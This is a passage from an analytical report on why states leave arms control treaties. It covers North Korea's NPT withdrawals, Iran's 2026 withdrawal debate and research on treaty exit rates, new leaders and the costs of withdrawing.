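Both sides fell behind schedule. Workers poured the first concrete for the reactors only in August 2002, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*. The inspectors had estimated in 2000 that they would need three to four years to check North Korea's original declaration, and North Korea would not even discuss a programme for this. The consortium planned to deliver the first key parts in mid-2005, and the checks had to begin by about mid-2002 to meet that date. Another confrontation over inspections was therefore coming, whoever was US president.

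Bush took a harder line on North Korea than Clinton had. In October 2000 Clinton sent his secretary of state to Pyongyang to discuss a deal on missiles. In March 2001 Bush told South Korea's president that he doubted North Korea would keep its agreements, and he paused the talks for a policy review. In June the review concluded that the United States should seek "improved implementation" of the Agreed Framework, so Bush did not formally drop it. But in January 2002 he grouped North Korea with Iraq and Iran in an "axis of evil".

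That October James Kelly, an assistant secretary of state, visited Pyongyang. The United States announced on October 16 that North Korean officials had told him they had a programme to enrich uranium for weapons, though North Korea later denied having said so. Enrichment would have let the country build a bomb without the frozen plutonium plants. In November the consortium decided to stop the oil deliveries.

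North Korea announced on December 12 that it was ending the freeze. It began cutting the inspectors' seals and disabling their cameras on December 22, and ordered the inspectors to leave the country on December 27. On January 6, 2003, the IAEA's board called on North Korea to cooperate fully. On January 10, North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT. The United Nations' *Statement attributable to the Spokesman for the Secretary-General* noted that no member had done so in the 33 years since the treaty took effect.

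RFE/RL described the announcement at the time as familiar brinkmanship, since similar threats in 1993 and 1994 had won North Korea energy supplies. This time the Bush administration said it would talk but would not pay North Korea to keep promises it had already made. In a joint statement from six-nation talks in September 2005, North Korea agreed to give up its nuclear programme in exchange for aid and security guarantees. It carried out its first nuclear test on October 9, 2006.

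### Has North Korea legally left?

North Korea counted its 1993 notice towards the three months' notice the treaty requires for withdrawal. According to NTI, an American non-proliferation group, the general view is that North Korea had to give full notice again and so left on April 10, 2003.

The dispute began over wording from 1993. Western lawyers held that North Korea had stopped its exit before the deadline and was still a member. According to WISE International, an anti-nuclear network, the North Korean government held that it had already left and was only delaying the effect while it talked to the United States. In April 1994 North Korea claimed a "unique status" under the treaty, in a statement reproduced in the IAEA's *Memorandum of DPRK Foreign Ministry* (1994).

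North Korea's argument is weak. The Vienna Convention lets a state cancel a notice before it takes effect but has no provision for pausing one. The notice period exists to give other members time to respond, and resuming a notice after a pause of nine and a half years would leave them only one day.

Nobody has settled whether North Korea is still a member of the NPT, because nobody clearly has the authority to. The IAEA says it cannot determine who belongs to the treaty because it is not a party to it. The members, the three depositary governments and the Security Council have never issued an agreed statement on North Korea's status, so Finke goes too far in saying that the United Nations does not recognize the withdrawal. After North Korea's 2006 nuclear test, the Security Council demanded that it retract its withdrawal announcement, which suggests it was still a member, but also that it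 return to the treaty, which suggests it had left.

The ambiguity over North Korea's membership suits the other members. Accepting its exit would concede that a country can break the treaty, get caught and then leave, while rejecting it would mean treating a nuclear-armed state as a member in breach, with a seat at their conferences. At the 2026 review conference, North Korea's UN envoy, Kim Song, complained that the United States and its followers were "groundlessly" questioning his country's status, Euronews (2026) reported.

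### Which change of government mattered?

North Korea gave notice twice, under different leaders and different American presidents.

| | 1993 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader of North Korea | Kim Il Sung | Kim Jong Il |
| American president | Bill Clinton, seven weeks in office | George W. Bush, almost two years in office |
| Suspected violation | Undeclared plutonium | Uranium enrichment |
| IAEA board's demand | February 25 | January 6 |
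| Notice of withdrawal | March 12 | January 10 |
| American response | Direct talks and security assurances | Refusal to offer anything in return for compliance |
| Result | North Korea suspended its withdrawal | North Korea left |

The change of leader explains very little about North Korea's withdrawal. Kim Jong Il began his rule by signing an agreement to stay in the treaty, and both withdrawal notices came within about two weeks of a demand from the IAEA. The treaty had also been failing in North Korea since 1992, because inspectors could never confirm how much plutonium the country had.

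The change of government in Washington matters more. The freeze on plutonium had lasted eight years when the consortium, pressed by the Bush administration, cut off the oil over North Korea's enrichment programme. Enrichment was the slower route to a bomb, and American intelligence agencies later became less sure how far the programme had advanced by 2002. North Korea responded to the cutoff by returning to plutonium, the faster route. It expelled the inspectors, who had been watching about 8,000 used fuel rods. It then extracted plutonium from the rods and used plutonium in its first test.

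But North Korea was cheating before Bush took office. In March 2000 Clinton told Congress that he could not certify that North Korea was not seeking the means to enrich uranium, and in 2010 visiting American scientists saw a working enrichment plant there. If Al Gore had won in 2000, he would have received much the same intelligence about enrichment and faced the same dispute over inspections. He would probably have kept negotiating and supplying oil, and might have preserved the plutonium freeze for some years, but he is much less likely to have persuaded North Korea to give up both routes to a bomb.

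The 2000 US election probably affected when North Korea left, and helps to explain why nobody persuaded it to stay, as Clinton's officials had in 1993. North Korea's own conduct did more to cause the exit. Still, an election in one country can weaken another country's reasons for staying in a treaty, so counting only changes of leader in the state that leaves will miss some of the effect such changes have.

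### Iran stays in through a revolution

Iran signed the NPT in July 1968 and ratified it in February 1970, under the shah. The revolution of 1979 replaced the monarchy with an Islamic republic led by clerics, a far more drastic change than any election discussed so far. The new rulers left CENTO, a Western-backed alliance, and cancelled a defence agreement with the United States, but they stayed in the NPT. They probably had little reason to leave, because they had halted much of the shah's nuclear programme and so the treaty restricted almost nothing they wanted to do at the time.

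That changed when Iran began enriching uranium, but it did not leave the treaty. In January 2020 its foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, said Iran would quit the NPT if European governments took the nuclear dispute to the Security Council. They did so in August 2025, but Iran remained a member, so its threats to withdraw are weak evidence that it will.

### A new supreme leader

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. A strike that day killed Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader since 1989, and about 40 other senior officials, according to CBS News' *Iran names new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, Iranian state media reports*. On March 8 state media announced that the Assembly of Experts, a body of 88 clerics, had chosen his son Mojtaba to succeed him. Mojtaba was 57, had never held elected office and had close ties to the Revolutionary Guards, the most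 powerful branch of the armed forces.

Mojtaba Khamenei had still not appeared in public four months later. *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability*, a Reuters report by Hafezi and McDowall (2026), says he missed the main funeral ceremonies for his father and did not send even a written message. *Mojtaba Khamenei*, an AFP report carried in Space War, says he was reportedly wounded and that the dozen written messages he had issued by June repeated his father's confrontational ideology. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran's New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (2026) says a group of military, clerical and civilian figures is making the decisions and that it is unclear how much power he has. The regime survived, but it is uncertain who would make the final decision about the NPT.

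### The withdrawal bills of 2026

While Ali Khamenei was still leader, Iran's parliament voted to suspend cooperation with the IAEA, just after the twelve-day war of June 2025. Mehr News Agency's *الانسحاب من معاهدة حظر الانتشار النووي* reports that 221 of the 223 members present backed the suspension, which was to last until Iran's nuclear sites and scientists were safe and its right to enrich uranium was assured. Iran stayed in the treaty.

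After the war of February 2026 began, members of Iran's parliament registered at least ten bills to withdraw from the treaty. On September 20, Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) reported that lawmakers had sent one to the board that runs parliament's business. On September 29, Israel National News' *Iranian official* (2026) quoted the deputy speaker, Ali Nikzad, as saying that parliament would consider withdrawal. Zee News reported that Alireza Salimi, a member of the board, said on October 4 that withdrawal was "on the table".

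The calls then spread beyond parliament. On October 24 the Paydari Front, a hardline faction led by the former nuclear negotiator Saeed Jalili, demanded withdrawal, objecting that the treaty lets some countries have nuclear weapons and denies them to others. Khatiri (2026) reports this in *Iran considers leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty*, written for the Middle East Forum, an American advocacy group hostile to the Iranian government. In November the Assembly of Experts called leaving a "necessity" for deterring attacks, according to Gândul's *Iranul ia în calcul dezvoltarea bombei atomice*. The Assembly's position matters because it chose the new supreme leader.

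The government has been more cautious, though not always consistent. In June the foreign ministry's spokesman, Esmail Baghaei, said the government would have to withdraw if parliament passed a law to that effect, according to UA.News' *Iran registers 10 proposals to withdraw from NPT*. On October 31 Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, said it was unclear whether Iran would stay in the treaty after another war. The next day the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said Iran was a member and upheld its commitments. On November 23 Baghaei said Iran had not decided to leave, according to Sputnik's *伊朗外交部：伊朗目前仍是《不扩散核武器条约》缔约国，尚未决定退出* (2026).

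Parliament seems to be waiting for a decision from higher authorities before acting on the bills. Vestnik Kavkaza reported that Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs parliament's national security committee, said in November that parliament would legislate urgently once the state had decided. Manouchehr Mottaki, a former foreign minister now in parliament, claimed that all 290 members would sign if Mojtaba Khamenei agreed.

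Iran's leaders have several reasons to stay in the treaty. Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, a member of Azizi's committee, warned that leaving would suggest that Iran was building a bomb and would help other countries unite against it. Russia, which has offered to take Iran's most highly enriched uranium, also does not want Iran to leave, according to Kommersant's *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО*.

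Iran already has much of the freedom that withdrawal would give it. The Jewish Press' critical editorial *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026) reports that inspectors have had no access to Iran's key nuclear sites since June 2025 and cannot say what became of roughly 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. On November 29 Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear agency, repeated that the IAEA could not demand inspections of bombed sites until it condemned the attacks. Savage Minds' newsletter article *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* reports that the IAEA's board voted in September to refer Iran to the Security Council. North Korea responded to the board's demands by giving notice of withdrawal within days, but Iran has given none.

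In early December 2026 Iran was therefore still a member but refused much of the inspection the treaty requires. The memorandum it signed with the United States on June 18 had stalled over shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, and fighting had flared up intermittently since July. The American midterm elections in November seemed to have made another full-scale attack less likely for the time being, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). If Rezaei meant what he said, the lower risk of attack also made withdrawal less likely. Even if Iran gave notice in December, it would remain bound until March 2027.

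### Would the new leader be the cause?

A new supreme leader could remove one obstacle to building a bomb, and so one reason for staying in the treaty. Ali Khamenei issued a religious ruling against weapons of mass destruction, and President Masoud Pezeshkian has said that Iran's policy still follows it. On October 18 Ahmad Naderi, a member of parliament's leadership, suggested that Khamenei's son and successor, Mojtaba, might revise the ruling. Many analysts consider Mojtaba a hardliner, but he has left little public record of his views, so people outside his circle cannot tell whether he already wanted to leave the treaty when he took office.

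The pressure to leave the NPT began before the new leader's appointment. The lawmaker Hossein Ali Haji Deligani said in 2026 that he and his colleagues had drafted their withdrawal bill more than a year earlier, when Ali Khamenei was still in power. Khamenei kept Iran in the NPT after the bombing of June 2025. He died on the first day of a second and much larger war, so it is impossible to know whether he would have done the same after that one.

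The attack that killed Iran's old leader also gave the country its strongest reason to leave the treaty. If Iran withdraws in 2027, a list of treaty exits would show it leaving about a year after a change of leader, but the war would be the likelier cause.

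## How often do states leave treaties, and does a new leader raise the odds?

Five exits are too few to show how much a new leader raises the risk of withdrawal, especially when all five come from a list of agreements that failed. Researchers have compiled much larger records of treaty withdrawals, broken alliances and departures from international organizations. Exits are rare in these records, and most of the records don't include who had just taken power. Two comparisons that do account for leaders, one of alliances and one of American arms control decisions, suggest that a new leader matters mainly when he depends on different supporters than his predecessor did or comes from a party that has turned against treaties.

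### How rare withdrawals are

For his 2005 article, Helfer gathered the records of the United Nations, the International Labour Organization, the Council of Europe and other bodies that register treaties. He counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties, meaning those with more than two parties, between 1945 and 2004. States ratified such treaties 32,021 times in the same period, or about 21 times for every withdrawal.

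From 1975 onwards, a state left a multilateral treaty every ten days on average, but states belonged to so many treaties that the risk to any one membership was small. In ten of the twelve five-year periods Helfer examined, withdrawals came to between 0.5 and 1.3 percent of all ratifications since 1945, and the rate did not rise over time.

A rate of 1 percent in five years is about 0.2 percent a year. If every membership carried that risk independently, a treaty with 25 members would have nearly a four in five chance of losing at least one of them within 30 years. Far fewer treaties have actually lost a member, because withdrawals cluster. Of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, only 191, or 3.5 percent, had lost a member by the end of 2004. Helfer infers that a few treaties turned out badly for many members at once, although some of the 1,547 withdrawals were from treaties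 older than 1945.

Older treaties were more likely to have lost members. Of the 265 treaties in the oldest group, concluded between 1945 and 1949, 37 had lost at least one member by the end of 2004, and the other 228 (86 percent) had lost none. Helfer suggests that states may be abandoning outdated treaties, or that treaties have an average "shelf life". A simpler explanation is that states had 55 years to leave a treaty from 1949 and only five to leave one from 1999.

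Helfer counts every withdrawal equally, including some that mean very little. For example, a state that ratifies a revised labour convention may automatically leave the older version, and foreign ministries also withdraw from treaties that have fallen out of use. But the count omits threats to withdraw. The United States once gave notice that it would leave the Warsaw Convention on airline liability, then cancelled the notice after winning the changes it wanted.

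The count also leaves out treaties between two states, which governments end much more often. The records usually don't give a reason for leaving. Helfer could not tell from them whether a few countries accounted for most of the withdrawals, let alone whether new leaders did.

*Damaged Relations*, by the political scientist Averell Schmidt, uses a larger dataset of 2,579 multilateral treaties from 1945 to 2010, with 74,255 ratifications and 1,430 withdrawals. Withdrawals are less than 2 percent of ratifications in Schmidt's data and nearly 5 percent in Helfer's, so the figure depends heavily on which treaties and ratifications a researcher includes.

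Schmidt also separated unilateral exits, in which one state leaves while others remain bound, from coordinated ones such as the end of the Warsaw Pact in 1991. Of the 1,430 withdrawals, 572 were unilateral, and 222 of those were the first from their treaty. Nine of the 222 were from security treaties. Schmidt's data contain 244 multilateral security treaties, so fewer than 4 percent had a first unilateral exit in 65 years.

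### Who leaves international organizations

The political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas have studied what predicts a state's exit from an international organization, and summarized their findings in 2026 on the political science website Good Authority. Their data cover 534 organizations and 198 countries, and include 488 exits between 1914 and 2022. The state withdrew in 387 of these, and the organization excluded it in the other 101, usually temporarily. Withdrawals occurred in 2 percent of country-years, with each country counted once for every year it existed.

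States were significantly more likely to withdraw when their government's preferences had moved away from those of the average member, or when the state was losing power. The finding about preferences is relevant to new leaders because an election can change what a government wants within months. But preferences can also diverge under one leader, or because the other members change, so this does not directly test whether a new leader makes withdrawal more likely.

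Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found no support for two popular explanations of why countries leave international organizations. Countries did not leave more often as they became more involved in the world economy. Countries with populist leaders complained more about organizations but did not leave them at a higher rate.

About two thirds of the withdrawing governments wanted to negotiate changes, and half of the states that withdrew later returned. This kind of bargaining works best when the organization survives the departure. A treaty between two states ends when a withdrawal takes effect, so the bargaining has to happen during the notice period. In 1993, North Korea obtained direct talks with the United States by giving notice that it would withdraw from the NPT.

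A state can also lose its membership against its new rulers' wishes after a violent change of government. Almost 70 percent of the exclusions followed coups, seriously flawed elections or large losses of democracy and human rights. African regional organizations excluded Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger after coups, and by December 2024 all three planned to leave the West African bloc ECOWAS altogether. None of the arms control treaties in the five cases penalizes a coup, so a change of government could not lead to an exit from them in this way.

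The count includes only organizations with a founding treaty, at least three members and an independent secretariat. North Korea's 1994 departure from the International Atomic Energy Agency therefore counts, but its departure from the NPT does not. The definition also excludes New START, because it had no permanent headquarters.

Averages over 198 countries can also hide unusual behaviour by one of them. Before 2026 the United States had left 18 international organizations, never more than two in a year. On January 7, 2026, Donald Trump announced that it would leave 66 international institutions, six of which meet the researchers' definition of an international organization. If all six exits go through, that one announcement will have raised the country's total by a third.

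### New leaders and their supporters

Political scientists have tested the effect of new leaders most directly on alliances. Brett Ashley Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel compared new leaders who depended on the same parties and groups for support as their predecessors with new leaders who depended on different ones. In autocracies, new leaders with different supporters were more likely to break an alliance, but in democracies a change of supporters made little difference.

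A succession matters more when it changes which interests hold power. When a ruler dies and his chosen heir keeps the support of the same army and party, the interests that produced the country's alliances are still in charge. If a different class, region or faction takes power in an autocracy, little may stop it from abandoning earlier commitments. Elected leaders usually face a legislature, a civil service and voters who supported the old policy, and they may need some of those voters themselves.

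Kim Jong Il inherited his father's supporters, so on this theory his succession should not have endangered North Korea's membership of the NPT, and there is little sign that it did. Iran is a more instructive case because the 1979 revolution brought a wholly different coalition to power. The new government dropped the shah's Western alliances but stayed in the NPT.

That contrast is a reason to be cautious about applying findings on alliances to arms control. An alliance commits a state to help a friend, so new rulers with different friends have a reason to drop it. Arms control agreements are often made between rivals, and they restrict weapons that new rulers may or may not want. A change of coalition matters less if both coalitions are content without the weapon.

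The finding about democracies fits the American cases badly. Each of the four American withdrawals came after the White House had changed parties, which, according to the finding, should make little difference in a democracy. This may be because American voters and legislators, unlike those in the theory, no longer hold presidents to agreements made by the other party. Comparing different periods of American history could help check this.

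### What American presidents did with 24 decisions

One comparison covers 24 American decisions on arms control treaties, from the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 to the extension of New START in 2021. In 15, the United States concluded or extended an agreement. In the other nine, it refused to sign a treaty, failed to ratify one, withdrew its signature or left one.

The comparison records whether each of four conditions was present:

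- The president was a Republican.
- Conservative Republicans were strong in the Senate. The measure multiplies the average ideology score of Republican senators, taken from their voting records, by the number of seats they held, and uses the level of 1995 as its dividing line.
- The treaty was lopsided, because it gave a rival better terms, left out a major power or faced a violation that both American parties acknowledged.
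- The Cold War was over.

The method, qualitative comparative analysis, identifies combinations of conditions that occur with the same outcome. It does not estimate how much each condition adds to the probability of that outcome, and 24 cases would be too few to do so.

Democratic presidents failed to bring the United States into lopsided treaties. Jimmy Carter halted ratification of SALT II, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979. Under Bill Clinton, the United States did not sign the landmine ban, and the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1999. Republican presidents rejected or left treaties when conservatives were strong in the Senate. This combination accounts for the exits from the INF and Open Skies treaties, the refusals to join bans on cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, and Donald Trump's withdrawal of Barack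 Obama's signature from the Arms Trade Treaty.

A Republican president alone was not enough to put treaties at great risk. During the Cold War, when the party's conservative faction in the Senate was weaker, Republicans supported arms control agreements, including one in 1972 that gave the Soviet Union a higher limit on missiles. A switch from a Democratic to a Republican president therefore put treaties at much greater risk after the mid-1990s than in the 1970s.

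The senators' role helps explain why new presidents withdrew from treaties that others had already wanted to leave. Marco Rubio introduced a bill in 2014 demanding consequences for Russia's arms control violations. In October 2019, before Trump announced that the United States would leave Open Skies, Ted Cruz and Tom Cotton introduced a resolution calling for withdrawal. Obama faced the same Russian violation of the INF Treaty as Trump, but he did not depend on senators who wanted to leave the treaty.

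The four conditions account for 21 of the 24 decisions, but the ABM withdrawal is one of the three exceptions. The same combination of conditions held when George W. Bush left that treaty in 2001, when he signed the Moscow Treaty in 2002, and when his father signed START I, which cut long-range nuclear weapons, in 1991. Something else must therefore explain the withdrawal, and the obvious candidate is the missile defence that the ABM Treaty blocked.

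The comparison also omits the Iran nuclear deal, because the Senate never voted on it. It includes only decisions to act, so it leaves out presidents who kept a troubled treaty they had inherited, as Ronald Reagan did when he refused to leave the ABM Treaty over the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk. Without such cases, nobody can calculate how often a Republican president with a conservative Senate leaves the treaties he inherits. Even with them, the 24 decisions include only three exits from treaties in force, all under Republicans, which is too few to calculate a rate.

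### Does the legal form protect an agreement?

American presidents can choose between several forms of binding agreement. A treaty needs two thirds of the Senate, while a congressional-executive agreement needs only a simple majority in each house. Congress often approves agreements of a certain kind in advance by passing a law that authorizes them. Presidents have increasingly preferred to avoid the two-thirds vote, and legal scholars disagree about whether they lose anything by doing so.

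*Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (Nyarko 2019) measures how long US international agreements last. The State Department publishes a yearly list of the agreements that bind the United States, and an agreement that has ended drops off the list. Nyarko, a legal scholar, analyzed 7,966 agreements concluded between 1982 and 2012 with the statistical methods that medical researchers use to compare patients' survival. He took account of each agreement's subject and partner country, the president, and whether Democrats and Republicans shared control of government. Treaties lasted longer than comparable congressional-executive agreements. Nyarko likens the treaty to a "pinky promise", a more serious form of commitment.

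His explanation is that a president has to use time and political favours to win the two-thirds vote, and doing so shows foreign governments that the president means to keep the agreement and that the opposition accepts it. Foreign governments seem to believe this, since they sometimes ask for a formal treaty. But presidents may also choose the treaty form for agreements that would have lasted anyway, and statistical controls cannot fully rule this out.

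The political scientist Barbara Koremenos raised a different objection in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (2019). She points out that an agreement may leave the list because it has reached the end date its negotiators chose. Nyarko's method counts that as a failure, just like a withdrawal. In Koremenos's random sample of 234 agreements from around the world, more than half had a fixed term. Among the 76 that included the United States, executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to have a fixed term.

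A fixed term can make cooperation last longer. The 1962 International Coffee Agreement set export quotas to support coffee prices. African producers, whose harvests were growing, would not have accepted permanent quotas that favoured Brazil and Colombia. Because the agreement expired, its members could divide the quotas again in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 to 30.8 percent. Cooperation continued for decades through these short agreements. Koremenos also notes that states may accept a permanent treaty because it demands little of them.

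Her criticism seriously weakens Nyarko's result as evidence about broken promises, because his measure combines expiry, replacement and withdrawal, and only withdrawal bears directly on whether a new president will keep a predecessor's commitments. Other scholars doubt that the treaty form makes withdrawal harder. Oona Hathaway argued in 2008 that a president would generally find it harder to leave a congressional-executive agreement unilaterally than a treaty, because Congress as a whole has passed the agreement into law. Koremenos has found that about 70 percent of international agreements contain withdrawal clauses, which a president can use whatever form the agreement takes.

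Even if treaties do last longer, Democratic presidents may find it harder than Republicans to get arms control treaties through the Senate, according to *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz 2018). Opponents can more easily portray a Democrat as too trusting of a rival, so he has to win over hawkish senators with concessions on other policies. To win approval of New START in 2010, Obama raised his budget for modernizing nuclear weapons to 85 billion dollars. Thirteen Republicans voted for the treaty and 26 against it. In 33 Senate votes on security treaties between 1948 and 2020, the share of senators voting no was significantly higher under Democratic presidents.

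A Democratic president who cannot get a treaty through the Senate may settle for a promise that the next president can abandon without notice, as Obama did with the Iran nuclear deal. Nyarko's data cover only binding agreements, so they cannot be used to measure this risk.

### What leaving costs

A new leader might hesitate to leave a treaty if other governments punished the exit. To test whether they do, Schmidt took the 222 first unilateral exits and looked at how often other states ratified treaties to which the departing state already belonged, before and after it left. He compared the change among the remaining members of the abandoned treaty with the change among states that had never joined it but were similar in trade, military resources, level of democracy and past cooperation with the departing state.

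Over the seven years after an exit, the remaining members ratified 7.9 percent fewer such agreements than the comparison group. For a typical treaty with 25 members, that means 339 ratifications instead of an expected 368, or a little over one fewer per member. The gap was 5.3 percent after one year and reached 9.8 percent after four. States outside the treaty did not change their behaviour.

Withdrawals are public, so the lack of reaction among outsiders is surprising if leaving a treaty gives a state a general reputation for unreliability. Schmidt argues that governments respond to their own experience, and members experience the broken commitment and its consequences directly, while outsiders only observe them. When the United States left the Iran deal, for example, Iran's president said that mutual trust was gone. Australia's prime minister, whose country was not part of the deal, regretted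 the decision but remarked that Trump had long promised it.

Exits from security and economic treaties also reduced cooperation in other fields, and exits that drew more public attention had larger effects. Schmidt had only nine security cases, so he added a historical one, France's 1966 exit from the agreement governing the status of NATO forces. France's allies had known what it intended, but they still reacted angrily and tried to punish it.

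Schmidt found no drop in ratifications before the exit, which counts against the view that the withdrawal was only a symptom of relations that had already soured. But his method is less able to isolate the effect of an exit when a new leader leaves a treaty soon after taking office, because the remaining members might also be reacting to the leader's wider hostility towards them, which would begin at about the same time. Comparing members with outsiders accounts for distrust of the leader that all governments share, but not for quarrels mainly with fellow members.

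The measured loss of cooperation is probably too small to stop a leader who strongly wants to leave. Members' cooperation was still below its earlier level ten years after the exit, longer than an American president can normally serve, so a president who withdraws would leave part of that loss to successors. Ratifications are also a crude measure of trust, because they do not reflect demands for guarantees like Iran's in 2021, or the military response of a rival that no longer has to observe a limit.

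### How instability can produce agreements

New leaders also make agreements, and political upheaval may even help. The political scientist Jane Vaynman catalogued about 225 arms control agreements since 1713. In *Enemies in Agreement*, she argues that governments are more likely to reach such agreements when a rival's domestic politics become volatile, because they are then less sure what the rival will do.

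Her argument starts from the drawbacks of inspections, which take money and staff and may reveal weaknesses that a rival could exploit in a war. If a government is 90 percent sure that another state will show restraint without a formal agreement, these drawbacks outweigh the benefits of inspections, so the two states rely on an informal understanding. If the government is instead 90 percent sure that its rival would cheat, it sees no point in any agreement.

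A change of leadership can push a state's estimate of the chance that its rival will cooperate towards 50 percent, whether that estimate was high or low. States that trusted each other then have a reason to write their understanding down and exchange some information, which Vaynman calls hedging. States that distrusted each other now see a chance that cooperation might work, because the rival is less predictable, even if it doesn't seem friendly. They may take a risk on it if inspections are strict enough to catch cheating. Vaynman calls this risking.

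Vaynman's opening example is the INF Treaty. On September 10, 1987, Reagan and his senior advisers discussed the remaining disputes over the treaty, above all how much inspection to require. The advisers disagreed about whether the new leaders in Moscow meant to cooperate. Soviet officials also had doubts about Washington. In late 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers had noted Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran-Contra scandal over secret arms sales and the Republicans' losses in the midterm elections. Vaynman thinks these doubts probably made the treaty possible, though she admits that precise accounts of Soviet thinking are scarce.

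Other agreements fit the pattern. Serious negotiations on the Iran deal followed Hassan Rouhani's election in 2013, and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework three months after Kim Il Sung died. Neither is strong evidence, because Rouhani's election gave other governments reason for hope as well as doubt, and Kim Il Sung had offered to freeze his nuclear programme before he died.

The theory also implies that some changes of government should make agreement harder. It depends on events that make a rival unsure what to expect, but a candidate who wins after promising for months to abandon an agreement removes that doubt. Vaynman's argument is about how agreements are made, so it leaves open how long they last. Strict inspections can reassure a suspicious government that its rival is complying, but they cannot restrain a government that objects to the terms, as Trump did to those of the Iran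 deal.

### Where the five exits fit

Few of the five exits appear in the large sets of data, either because of the kind of agreement or because of its date.

| Data | Which of the five exits they include | Reason for the gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawals counted by Helfer and Schmidt | At most North Korea's from the NPT | ABM and INF had two parties, Open Skies ended for the United States in 2020, and the Iran deal was not a treaty |
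| Exits from international organizations | None | None of the five agreements meets the definition of an organization |
| Broken alliances | None | None of the five was an alliance |
| The 24 American decisions | ABM, INF and Open Skies | The Iran deal was not a treaty, and the NPT exit was North Korea's |
| Agreements studied by Nyarko | None | ABM dates from before 1982, and the INF and Open Skies exits came after the data end in 2012 |

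The INF and Open Skies treaties would count as lasting in Nyarko's data because both were still in force in 2012. Research that ended a decade ago could not have included the recent American withdrawals, and the pattern may have changed since.

The older data still help us judge the absolute risk. Between 1945 and 2010, new leaders took office hundreds of times in countries that belonged to multilateral security treaties, but Schmidt found only nine first unilateral exits from such treaties. Even if new leaders had made all nine exits, the chance that any one new leader would leave a treaty would have been tiny. A change of leader could therefore make exit several times more likely, and most treaties would still remain intact.

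The risk of American withdrawal since the mid-1990s looks considerably higher, at least when a Republican president takes over with a strongly conservative party in the Senate. This pattern fits the Open Skies exit well. It also fits the INF exit, though the comparison cannot separate the effect of the president's preferences from that of another year of failed talks with Russia. It does not explain why Bush left the ABM Treaty.

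Nobody has assembled comparable data on political commitments such as the Iran deal. The US exit from that deal is the one most clearly caused by a change of government, but we can study it only as a single case.

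## Which restraints ended without a change of government, and which survived one?

The Iran deal is the clearest case of a new government ending an agreement, but even a dozen such cases would not show that new governments make exits more likely. The five main exits were selected for study because they happened, which leaves out the agreements that new leaders kept and the ones that long-serving leaders abandoned. Judging the effect of a new leader requires both.

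### What a fair comparison needs

All five agreements ended under leaders who had inherited them, but today's leaders also inherited almost every older treaty that is still healthy. A fair comparison needs to show how often agreements ended and how often they survived, both soon after a change of leader and under leaders who had been in office for some time.

Counting from signature, the ABM, INF and Open Skies treaties passed to a new American president 15 times in total, and the new president withdrew in three of those cases. Counted the same way, re-elected presidents began a second term under one of these treaties nine times, and none of them withdrew from it during that term. The nine include Bill Clinton's second term under Open Skies, which did not take effect until 2002. The difference could be due to chance. If the three exits had fallen at random among the 24 cases, all three would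 have come under new presidents about 22 percent of the time. Adding the Iran deal, which only Donald Trump inherited, lowers the figure to 14 percent. Trump also made three of the four exits, so they are hardly independent.

The gap could also be a selection effect. Presidents who badly want to leave a treaty usually do so before running for re-election, so those who reach a second term with the treaty intact were mostly content with it.

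Many other countries do not change leaders on a fixed schedule, so it is reasonable to count a change as recent if a new leader took office in the two years before the decision to leave. Nobody has counted how many arms control restraints ended and how many survived, with and without a recent change, but there are cases of all four.

### Russia leaves under the same leader

Vladimir Putin has led Russia since the end of 1999, including four years as prime minister. In that time Russia has left Open Skies and one other major arms control treaty, suspended a third and revoked its ratification of a fourth.

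The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe limited the tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters that NATO and the Soviet bloc could keep between the Atlantic and the Urals. Putin suspended Russia's participation in December 2007, although the treaty did not provide for suspension. He complained that NATO had expanded while its members refused to ratify a revised version agreed in 1999. NATO members replied that Russia first had to withdraw its troops from Georgia and Moldova. Russia formally left in November 2023, and most of the remaining parties then suspended the treaty too.

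The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids all nuclear explosions, but it has never entered into force because several states that must ratify it, including the United States, have not done so. Putin signed Russia's ratification into law in 2000. In November 2023 he signed a law revoking it, saying that Russia should be in the same position as the United States. Russia is still a signatory, so it has stepped back from the treaty without fully leaving it. The case is still useful because the same leader approved the ratification and revoked it.

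New START is an intermediate case. Dmitry Medvedev signed it for Russia in 2010, while Putin was prime minister, and Putin suspended it in February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine. He argued that Russia could not let Americans inspect its nuclear bases while the West was helping Ukraine to attack them, and that Russia and the United States had signed earlier treaties in "a climate of trust" that no longer existed. Russia said it would still observe the treaty's numerical limits.

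Russia had no change of leader before any of these decisions. Its relationship with the West had changed, and Putin did much to change it. A long-serving leader therefore offers a treaty less protection than one might expect, because his aims can shift and he has no opposition to hold him to earlier promises. But Russia remains in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which lets it keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to most of its neighbours.

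### New START runs out

New START ended without the United States or Russia withdrawing. The treaty capped each country at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, 700 deployed launchers and 800 launchers in total, and provided for inspections and data exchanges, according to RTVE's *Rusia abre la puerta a un diálogo sobre "los riesgos nucleares"* (2026).

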